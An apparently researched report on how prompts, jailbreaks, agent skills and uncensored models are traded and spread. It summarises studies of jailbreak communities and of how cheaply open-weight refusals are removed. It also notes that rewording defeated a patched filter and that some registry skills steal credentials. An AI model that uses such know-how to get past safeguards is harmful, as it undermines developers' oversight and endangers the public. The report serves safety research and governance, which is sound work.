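# Markets in prompts, jailbreaks and modified models, and how they spread AI capabilities

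## What does it mean to elicit a capability, and what is traded?

People share, sell and package ways of getting more out of AI models. Some websites sell well-made instructions for ordinary tasks, such as writing product descriptions. Other people circulate tricks for getting answers that a developer trained its model to withhold, or hand out whole models that they have altered to stop the refusals. All of these work on a model that already exists, and people want them for much the same reason, which is that the model can do more than they manage to get out of it.

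### Models, prompts and safeguards

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these by training, an automatic process that gradually adjusts them until the program predicts an enormous body of writing well. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it can be a single question or several pages of directions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. The resulting model is also called a fine-tune, and its maker often shares it in a public repository.

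Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This refusal training is one of several safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the American developer Anthropic about its model Claude Fable 5, describes others. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check an exchange as it happens and block it when they detect a harmful request or answer. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, and a follow-up post adds controls on who gets access. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Someone who gets a request past the classifier may therefore have obtained only a harmless answer from within this margin.

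How well safeguards hold depends a good deal on where the model runs. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can add a classifier, ban an account or fix a weakness at any time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained-in refusals. The report adds that whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier that came with it, and that the developer cannot patch a weakness later because the copies are on other people's machines. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so it no longer refuses.

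### Two reasons a capability stays out of sight

A latent capability is something a model can do when used in the best available way, whether or not ordinary users get it to. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability through prompts, tools, surrounding software or further training.

When someone asks a model to find the flaw in a piece of software, the model may refuse. It may also try and fail because the user typed one vague sentence and gave it no way to run the code, even though it could have found the flaw in minutes with better instructions and tools. A jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, overcomes refusal. Good prompts, tools and agent instructions make up for the user's lack of skill. Fine-tuning can do either or both, since further training can remove refusals and can also make a model better at a particular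 kind of work. AISI found that small open models could rival larger ones at persuasion after training aimed at it.

Rules for testing models also distinguish refusal from lack of skill. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a binding evaluation standard for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign it. Testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. Signatories must also at least match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", using methods such as tools, supporting software, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. A developer can hardly do that without some idea of what misuse actors can obtain, which includes what other people share or sell.

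Eliciting a capability takes considerable skill. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that encourage a model to plan or split up a task, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, having several copies of a model criticise one another's work, and agent scaffolds. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job in steps, and a model set up this way is called an agent. AISI describes elicitation as inconsistent and hard to carry over from one model or task to another, which helps explain why people would rather copy a working setup than build their own. By one estimate, the gains can be as large as those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computation.

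The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs for a given user and how it performs under the best known elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea to AISI and two research organisations, Apollo Research and METR. It also shows how small faults can add up to a large gap. If nine aspects of a setup each retain 90% of the best performance, and they act independently, the user gets 0.9⁹ of it, or about 39%. The paper notes that independence is a simplification, because a strong choice on one aspect can make up for a weak choice on another. But a casual user on a free account, with a short prompt, no tools and reasoning switched off, is behind on several aspects at once. Readers of published research often cannot tell how large the gap was. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% disclosed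 whether reasoning was on or off.

Jailbreaks differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattack or biology, and a narrow one works for only a few. Definitions vary somewhat. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Anthropic requires only that it unblock an entire class of harmful behaviour. Below narrow harmful jailbreaks, Anthropic adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which get a user into the safety margin but no further. How a jailbreak is classified can affect whether a model stays available. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak led to a suspension of Claude Fable 5.

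### An example with invented numbers

The table gives made-up figures for one hard task that a model's developer has trained it to refuse. In this example, expert testers have a version without safeguards, and everyone else has the public version.

| Version and method | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Without safeguards, best known elicitation | 50% |
| Without safeguards, plain prompt | 20% |
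| Public version, which refuses | 0% |
| Public version, jailbreak and plain prompt | 15% |
| Public version, jailbreak and good supporting software | 40% |

The latent capability is 50%, so a user whose request is refused faces an elicitation gap of 50 points. A jailbreak alone raises the score to 15% and leaves a gap of 35 points. Good supporting software then adds another 25 points, which reduces the gap to 10. This know-how adds more than the jailbreak does, but it would add nothing on its own, because a model that refuses scores zero even with excellent software. The 15 and the 25 are therefore not really separate contributions that someone could buy in either order.

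A plain prompt scores 20% on the version without safeguards and 15% through the jailbreak. The five-point gap represents accuracy lost to the jailbreak itself, whose extra text or odd phrasing can make the answers worse. This loss may be small for the best jailbreaks. The universal jailbreaks that AISI developed in its own tests extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An uncensored model avoids this loss because its user needs no jailbreak, though a clumsy alteration can damage a model in other ways. A packaged service, which hides a jailbreak or an altered model behind a simple interface, could take a customer from 0% to 40% in one purchase. It could also offer only the 15% jailbreak through a web page, and the customer may have no easy way to tell the difference.

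The elicitation gap is how far a result falls short of the model's best. People judging danger more often want to know the capability gain, also called uplift, which is the improvement over what the user could already do. If freely available tools would get the same person to 12% (one more invented figure), the jailbreak alone yields a capability gain of 3 points and the jailbreak with software a gain of 28. The gain can change over time even if the model doesn't, because other tools change. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when on Anthropic's assumption no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been high. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak yields no gain.

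Any measured gap is a minimum, because the best known elicitation can improve. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release. If somebody found a setup next year that reached 60% on the invented task, every gap above would widen by ten points without any user doing worse.

The usefulness of a given success rate also depends on who can check the answers. If the user can easily tell whether an attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or does not, they can keep trying. Five independent attempts at 40% give a 92% chance of at least one success, and five at 15% give 56%, though these figures overstate the user's chances because real attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Repetition helps a novice much less when only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one.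 Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks assigns a lower capability gain in that case, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement, and it scores skill with language models on a separate axis. The trade mostly passes on skill with language models, because knowledge of the subject is harder to put in a prompt.

### The goods and where they change hands

Five kinds of good matter here.

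- A prompt is text that a buyer or reader can reuse. The elaborate kind, the "mega-prompt", sets out context, aims, constraints, steps and the form of the output, and *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) connects the demand for such prompts to the trouble that non-experts have in writing good ones.
- A jailbreak may be a block of text to paste in or a procedure to follow. It removes an obstacle and adds no skill.
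- Agent instructions are directions, sometimes with small programs attached, that tell an agent how to carry out a particular kind of job with its tools.
- An altered model is a fine-tune that its maker shares as a file. It may be uncensored, or better at some task, or both.
- A packaged service gives access to somebody else's jailbreak, altered model or supporting software, usually for a fee, and asks very little of the customer.

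The venues range from open shops to closed groups. Prompt marketplaces operate publicly and lawfully. PromptBase sells individual prompts for $2.99 to $29.99, while AIPRM members upload and reuse prompts without buying them individually. Forums and chat groups carry both prompts and jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected both from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, so its data cover an early period. Public repositories host altered models that anyone can download. Underground marketplaces sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to a press release carried by the news agency AAP in February 2026 for the International AI Safety Report, an expert review. Several developers also pay outside researchers for reports of jailbreaks through bounty programmes, so a person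 who finds one may have more than one possible buyer.

Much of this exchange involves no payment, but it is still a market in the sense that it serves most of the functions of a paid one. People with a skill supply people without it, and users sort the good from the bad. On one of the websites that Shen and colleagues studied, visitors voted on how well each jailbreak worked. Contributors can earn standing with their peers instead of money. Sellers can also take a jailbreak from a public forum and put it inside a paid product, and Shen and colleagues noted that jailbreak prompts were increasingly appearing in underground services. Counting only sales would therefore miss where many of the goods originate. But because free goods have no price, an observer has to judge demand from votes, downloads and how long an item stays in use, all of which are easier to inflate than payments.

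### Speed and warning

The two questions about this trade that bear most directly on safety are how fast it turns a latent capability into one that ordinary or malicious users can apply, and whether someone monitoring the trade could anticipate problems.

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable systems and strengthen rules. Strong safeguards lengthen the buffer, and a trade in ways around them can shorten it. CNAS offers a rough scale for how widely a jailbreak has spread. At the low end, a single sophisticated team has it. Further up, moderately capable groups share methods among themselves, then someone publishes the technique, and finally someone publishes a prompt that anybody can paste. The speed of spread is largely a matter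 of how long a jailbreak takes to move up this scale and how many never reach the top.

Warning depends on lead time, the time between a signal and the harm or availability it warns of. For some goods, this may be close to zero. When someone posts a working jailbreak on a public forum, the post is both the signal and the release, so an observer can at best anticipate the harm. Discussion of partly successful attempts, or a rising price for a jailbreak of a particular model, might come earlier, if outsiders can see it and distinguish it from boasting.

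## How do lawful prompt markets work?

The lawful trade is the easiest part of the market to observe, because the shops publish their prices and anyone can read most of the free prompts. It gives a fair picture of what people want from a model when they have no reason to hide it.

### Paid shops and free libraries

PromptBase has more than 310,000 prompts for text, image and video models and more than 500,000 users, according to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*. The software review site G2 gives the same number of prompts on its page *Prompbase*, and reports that PromptBase keeps 20% of a sale made through its marketplace and nothing when the buyer arrives through the seller's own link. These figures probably all come from the company, and some registered users may never have bought anything. Even so, with fewer than two users per prompt, PromptBase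 must have many prompts that hardly anyone buys.

AIPRM, a browser extension that puts a shared prompt library inside ChatGPT, has far fewer prompts but more users. It reports over two million users for about 5,400 prompts, and also claims two million on its Chrome Web Store page, *AIPRM for ChatGPT*. But a tracking site, ExtScope's *AIPRM for ChatGPT*, showed about one million in early June 2026, with no growth over the week. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes people who have since removed the extension.

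People also share prompts for free on FlowGPT, a site that has carried jailbreaks too, and in public computer code. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) extracted 57,640 different prompts from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. The search covered only two common ways of sending a prompt to a model, so the true number is surely higher. Firms can use services such as PromptHub and PromptLayer to store and share prompts within a team.

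Industry estimates put the whole prompt-marketplace business at about $1.4 billion in 2024. Based on the figures above, if every PromptBase user had bought one prompt at the top price of $29.99, the total would be only about $15 million. The estimates must either include much more than prompt sales or be far too high.

### Why prompts are hard to sell

A prompt costs almost nothing to copy, and buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have tried it. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general. Buyers have to see information to judge it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Prompts are a nearly pure case because the text is the entire product.

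Sellers get round this by showing what the prompt produces. *Online Prompt Pricing based on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Hierarchical Stackelberg Game* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how PromptBase customers browse sample images and pay for the prompt behind one they like. This works fairly well for pictures but less well for a prompt that analyses company accounts, because one good analysis is weak evidence about the next set of accounts, and the seller chose the sample. Buyers therefore also look at who is selling. Li and colleagues expect customers on a crowded platform to prefer sellers with good reputations and high sales, which makes it hard for a newcomer to sell even an excellent prompt.

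Sample outputs can also reveal the prompt behind them. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents a cheap method for working out a seller's template from a few sample images. According to *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the thief avoids paying the seller and can list the prompt on a rival site, and the original shop loses its commission. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a text model's answers also contain enough information to rebuild significant portions of the prompt. These are researchers' attacks, and the papers don't establish how often anyone steals a three-dollar prompt this way. A customer can do the same damage without technical skill by buying the prompt once and reposting it.

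### An early pricing model

On PromptBase, the seller sets the price. Li and colleagues thought this ignored what the buyer and the platform believed the prompt was worth, and in 2024 they proposed another way to price bundles of image prompts.

Their platform first has to learn which categories of prompt, such as scenery, are any good. It tries some, scores the images, updates each category's average and keeps choosing the categories with the highest scores. The three parties then move in turn. The consumer offers a price for the bundle, the platform decides how much of it to pass on, and each seller decides how much detail to put into the prompts. Each party anticipates how the later ones will respond, so the solution starts with the seller and works backwards. The seller's best level of detail is

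d = (p − bq) / 2aq

where p is the payment per unit of detail, q is the category's measured quality, and a and b determine how quickly detail becomes expensive to produce. Suppose a and b are both 1 and q is 0.5 (invented numbers). A payment of 2 then yields 1.5 units of detail, and a payment of 3 yields 2.5. The consumer gains less from each additional unit, which limits what they will offer.

Li and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated data. Their results show that such prices can be calculated, but not that real traders would accept them. The profit formulas also leave out copying. In the model, sellers are paid for every unit of detail, even though real sellers compete with free copies of their own work.

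### Why prices stay low

In 2024, prompts on PromptBase cost $2.99 to $6.99. The top price has since risen considerably, but many prompts don't sell even at the lowest price. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription to earn money from prompts that weren't selling. Subscribers pay $14 or $19 a month for ten downloads, and the seller gets $1.00 for each, compared with about $2.39 after commission from an ordinary $2.99 sale. By default, the subscription includes prompts that are more than 60 days old, cost $6.99 or less and haven't sold in the past 60 days. PromptBase suggests that a seller with 30 prompts in the subscription might make an extra $30 to $50 a month.

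Copying and free alternatives explain part of this. Another part is that newer models do better with plain requests, so buyers have less trial and error to avoid. Li and colleagues mention a software project whose logo took about $30 of paid attempts with DALL·E 2, an image model from 2022. At that rate, a tested prompt for a few dollars was a bargain. A prompt tuned to the quirks of an old model may also be no help with a new one. PromptBase's unsold stock fits this explanation, but it fits an oversupply of prompts equally well.

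### From prompts to agent skills

A seller can make a prompt harder to replace by putting more work into it, as with long, detailed mega-prompts. Agent skills go further, since each skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions (SKILL.md) and sometimes small programs and reference documents. An agent can have many skills available because it reads only each one's name and short description at startup. It opens the full instructions when a task seems to match, and the other files only if it needs them.

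Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that six accept the same standard location. *@skills* (2026) counted 54 different install directories across agents, though the sk
ill format is the same. Still, a skill written for one agent can now be used in another with little or no rewriting.

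Most skills are free, and some come from large companies. Amazon's cloud business publishes 138, Google publishes 92, and the payments company Stripe has its own set. These companies have an incentive to give skills away, since an agent that can use a company's service may bring it customers.

The repositories grew very quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compiles the early counts, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracks ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The largest count comes from Hugging Face's *skills 2m*, a dataset of public listings that includes copies.

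| Date | What the count covers | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One marketplace | 15,082 | Pandey and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The same marketplace | 73,193 | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Three platforms and GitHub, unique skills | 238,180 | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | ClawHub | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| June 2026 | ClawHub | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
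| July 2026 | ClawHub | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| July 2026 | Public listings, including copies | about 2.12 million | Hugging Face |

ClawHub's growth slowed from a net gain of about 350 listings a day between the March and June counts to about 130 a day over the next three weeks. The totals overstate how much know-how is on offer. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17,284 of the 138,133 skills left after removing exact copies came from one repository, and at least 14.4% of the skills carried an explicit sign that an AI had written them.

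Use is also uneven. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's listings received 47% of all downloads, and 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Downloads measure use only loosely, since people may never open what they download. But other sites rely on similar signals. *SkillTester* (2026) points out that *skills.sh* ranks its listings by usage while warning that it can't guarantee their quality or security.

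### Quality and security

Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8% of the skills they examined, but their checks include matters as small as repeating the skill's name as a heading, which 44% of skills do. More seriously, 52% don't specify when the agent should use them. To test whether faulty descriptions matter, they ran a simple keyword search over 20,000 skills. It ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when the description was sound and 82.6% when it was faulty, a modest difference. Many skills also seem to come from a single project and contain file paths or model names that won't suit anyone else. Well-chosen skills help agents finish tasks, but a user browsing a registry has no easy way to identify them.

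Skills also need upkeep because the tools they describe keep changing. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that skills on GitHub are revised a lot, mostly to refine or complete the instructions, with much less attention to testing and security.

A skill can harm the person who installs it, for instance by stealing passwords. Estimates of how many skills are harmful depend heavily on what researchers count. *SkillTester* cites an audit of 3,984 skills by Snyk that found some flaw in 37% and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Snyk sells security tools, so its figures deserve some caution, but *Context Matters* (2026) cites another study, of 31,132 skills, that found a vulnerability in 26.1%. A vulnerability is often just a careless mistake, whereas *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills that behaved maliciously when the researchers ran them. It found 157 in a collection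 of 98,380, or 0.16%. This is a minimum, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that had looked suspicious in a first screening. The platforms removed all 157.

Even a skill written in good faith directs an agent that may have access to the user's files and accounts. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run commands on the user's machine and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. These shares may not hold for the marketplaces as a whole, because the researchers left out the most and least popular skills. They also used an undisclosed scoring guide, and most of them work for private companies. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list only approves those tools in advance and doesn't stop the skill from using others. Of the 770 skills with such a list, 59% had one that understated what the skill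 could do.

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, with mixed results. ClawHub uses three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had checked. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a dataset by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues that comes partly from the foundation behind OpenClaw, documents the same kind of disagreement. Xiong and Zhang also had two people judge 180 skills. The best scanner caught about 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught about 22%. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ elsewhere on the site.

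### What people want, and how little of it is dangerous

Demand in these markets is overwhelmingly for help with ordinary work. AIPRM advertises prompts for marketing, sales and customer support. The most common subjects among the prompts that Basmov and colleagues found in public code were education, software, business and healthcare. Skills tend to be for programming. About half of those in Zhang and colleagues' collection deal with debugging, and about half with documentation. Models do this work without refusing, so buyers use the prompts and skills to save time or to make up for not knowing how to ask.

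In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare 98,440 skills from two registries with AI companies' usage policies. It marked 4,858 (4.93%) as violations, but people who checked a sample of these found roughly a quarter acceptable. About a third of the 4,858 fell under rules for high-risk professional advice. One was a competent tool for estimating whether intensive-care patients would die, which broke the rules because it didn't call for a clinician's review. The model marked 24 skills for weapons development and 10 for attacks on critical infrastructure, together at most one in about 2,900 of the skills examined.

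Cyberattack skills were much more common, with 1,134 listed. Some serve people who test systems with the owner's permission, but the same instructions work for people without it. On ClawHub, the median policy-breaking skill had slightly more downloads than the median acceptable one (261 versus 229), although acceptable skills had a higher average because a few were extremely popular. So there is some open demand for questionable tools, mostly for hacking, fraud and collecting personal data.

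A public registry is a poor place to look for the most dangerous material. Its operators scan listings and remove some of them, and anyone with seriously dangerous instructions has good reason to share them elsewhere.

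## How do jailbreak prompts spread between online communities?

Jailbreaks circulate partly on the same public sites as ordinary prompts and partly in chat groups that people join through an invitation link. Shen and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how jailbreaks move between these places, using data from roughly ChatGPT's first year, up to December 2023. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period, so the success rates they found are a poor guide to today's models. The sharing patterns may have changed less, since they depend more on people than on any particular model.

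### Collecting and grouping the prompts

The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord chat groups, three websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels, taking posts tagged as jailbreaks and everything from sources devoted to them, such as the website JailbreakChat. As a check, three people separately labelled 200 of the supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

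That agreement doesn't settle what should count as a jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched a larger set of prompts from the same project for universal jailbreaks only. They kept about 900 of the 2,674 distinct prompts. They discarded 1,036 from FlowGPT alone because these were role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content, that wouldn't work for anything else. The figure of 1,405 is therefore a count of what users called jailbreaks, and the number of general ways around a model's safeguards was probably much smaller.

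People often change a jailbreak before reposting it. To find related versions, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5, which left about 4,500 links out of nearly a million possible pairs. A standard algorithm then divided this network into 131 clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. Because the method follows copied text, an old trick restated in entirely new words would look like a new one, so ideas may have spread faster than these clusters suggest.

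About 91% of clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these involved two accounts, reached two sources and lasted 42 days, compared with 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days for the larger clusters. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works, which is surely part of the explanation. But they also tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5, and these succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 69% for prompts from the larger clusters. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many effective jailbreaks never spread widely, perhaps because of when or where people posted them.

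### From chat groups to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites last, after an average of 23 days. The earliest cluster, which also spread the most widely, first appeared in one Reddit community on January 8, 2023. Variants began appearing in other Reddit communities and on Discord about a month later. These dates are first sightings in 14 sources, and a prompt could have circulated privately before anyone posted it there.

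Clusters that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found members asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Developers can read a public jailbreak and train models to resist it. A member who posts the group's jailbreak may win admiration elsewhere, but everyone in the group risks losing a working jailbreak. This makes secrecy hard to maintain, but in this case it lasted more than three months among people who mostly knew each other only by username.

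In every month up to August 2023, Discord and Reddit together supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. By then FlowGPT was the only website still in the data, because JailbreakChat had stopped adding prompts after May and the data from AIPRM end in June, so the figures don't show that the whole trade moved to websites. FlowGPT contributed 405 jailbreaks over the whole period, more than any other source. All of the role-play prompts that Piet and colleagues discarded with their keyword search also came from FlowGPT, so some of the apparent move may reflect a growing taste for explicit fiction.

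FlowGPT made jailbreaks easier to use. Shen and colleagues saw people starting to combine jailbreaks with models and release them on websites as a kind of service, while Reddit and Discord became places to promote them. Visitors no longer had to copy a prompt from one site and paste it into another. FlowGPT also required uploaders to say which model their prompts were for. About 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% were for GPT-4, the more capable model.

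### How long a public jailbreak kept working

To measure success, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question rather than refusing or evading it. Even without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions, because the areas included legal opinions and political lobbying, where it seldom refused. Jailbreaks made far more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from 5% to 52% on average, and the best prompt reached 100%.

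Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Because a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, the researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Larger clusters, average | Larger clusters, best | Smaller clusters, average | Smaller clusters, best |
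|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update had little effect. After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts from the larger clusters (71%) worked less than 10% of the time. By then, a user was much less likely to get an answer by pasting in a typical public jailbreak than by just asking the question. The new version refused to do even simple arithmetic when the request included one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard that recognised the prompts.

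If so, slightly different wording was enough to get past it. Small random changes to the text of the best prompt raised its success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten tries to find a version that beat the original. The update was therefore a serious problem only for people who could do no more than copy and paste. Three unaltered prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time. Two of these came from Discord, which is what we would expect if secrecy keeps jailbreaks working longer, but three prompts are too few to prove it.

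### Originators, improvers, collectors and users

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most sharers were amateurs. Some of them must have written the prompt they posted, and others were probably passing on something they had seen elsewhere, but the two groups can't be separated in the data.

A much smaller group, just 28 accounts or 3.5% of accounts, kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared nine each on average, or roughly 250 prompts altogether, which is a little under a fifth of the total if none appears twice. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A developer's update can disable most public prompts at once, so the supply depends heavily on people who keep revising them. Their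 persistence also shows in the length of the prompts, which grew over the year and peaked in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But longer prompts didn't work noticeably better.

Some people collect jailbreak prompts in one place so that others don't have to search for them. JailbreakChat's founder gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own, according to Fortune (2023), and his newsletter had several thousand followers within a few months. Visitors could also submit jailbreaks, and the site ordered all of them by upvotes minus downvotes.

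A ranking like this helps newcomers, but it can also mislead them, because an old prompt has had longer to collect votes. In a simple model, Piet and colleagues assumed that a novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, v, and that an experienced user picks with probability proportional to how fast those votes are rising, dv/dt. As an invented example, suppose that one prompt has 900 net votes and gains 10 a week, while another has 100 and gains 90. The novice picks the older prompt 90% of the time, and the experienced user picks it 10% of the time. If the developer has just blocked that prompt, most novices will fail and most experienced users won't be affected. Piet and colleagues used these rules to simulate which jailbreaks people tried each day, and didn't observe real users' choices. On the real site, visitors could also change their votes, which would eventually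 have pushed a broken prompt down the list.

Ordinary users are the hardest group to study because many must have copied the prompt and left without voting or commenting. The comments under shared jailbreaks were often about whether the prompt worked at all.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a similar division of labour among people who use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Image makers and "educators" dominated the 4chan thread in the study, where people discussed altered models and jailbroken general-purpose ones. On Reddit, most people sharing resources were promoters, and the resources were often commercial tools. The researchers limited their Reddit analysis to commercial apps because other posts were too hard to sort, so their results don't show how many jailbreaks circulated there. Educators may matter most for how skills spread, since someone who understands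 a method can adapt it when a prompt fails.

### Why people do it

Many jailbreakers seem to enjoy the challenge. JailbreakChat's founder told Fortune that getting a model to give a blocked answer was "kind of like a video game". PsyPost, a psychology news site, also lists fun as a motive in its report on a study that asked skilled jailbreakers about their methods and reasons. Inie, one of the researchers, says that traditional cybersecurity experts had very little advantage in this field. That fits with the many amateurs Shen and colleagues found, and helps explain how hobbyists could produce so many working attacks.

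Reputation is a likely reason why someone would keep improving free jailbreaks for eight months, after the novelty has worn off, since few other rewards are visible. Some jailbreakers say they are helping make models safer by exposing their weaknesses.

The demand for adult content is easier to document. Such content makes up much of the material that Piet and colleagues discarded, and it appears in several of the larger clusters. Protest is difficult to demonstrate as a motive. Some popular jailbreaks cast the model as a character who has escaped its developer's rules. This story might reflect the writer's views about censorship, but it is meant to influence the model, and people would use it for that reason alone.

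Why someone wrote a jailbreak only loosely limits the harm it can do. A role-play prompt for explicit stories is little use to someone who wants malicious software, but a universal jailbreak written for amusement works just as well for a criminal.

### Changes since 2023

The Reddit community that specialised in ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies. Another possible reason is that members had traded tips for getting Google's and OpenAI's image tools to undress women in photographs, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos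 to bikinis* (2025), a newsletter's summary of a news report. Reddit has not confirmed either explanation.

At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026, and users who break the rule may lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb credits a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker with spotting the change, which had attracted little attention until then. People with large followings can also show a new jailbreak to a wide audience in a single post. This could greatly shorten the 23 days it takes for jailbreaks to move from chat groups to websites, though it is unclear how often these people post jailbreaks that were previously private.

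Former members of the Reddit community moved to Discord, and some began posting their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single company can take them down. The move makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find by chance, but it does much less to stop a determined person, who can join a Discord group in minutes. It may also slow the spread of prompts to the wider public if Discord groups still ask members to keep good ones to themselves.

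Researchers at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. People use X mainly for promotion, with links to Discord, although the report's author calls this part his subjective interpretation. This evidence is weaker than the academic studies because it comes from a security company, but its account of Discord matches what Shen and colleagues saw in 2023, when the most persistent improver of jailbreaks worked there.

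Developers have also changed their defences. In 2023, separate filters did little to stop public jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool, the best of three that Shen and colleagues tried, reduced the average success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 69% to 59%. Today's classifiers, by contrast, can block a harmful answer even when a jailbreak has worked on the model itself. Developers can also update a small classifier much more often than they can retrain a leading model. Piet and colleagues found that public jailbreaks changed slowly enough during 2023 for a regularly retrained detector to keep up.

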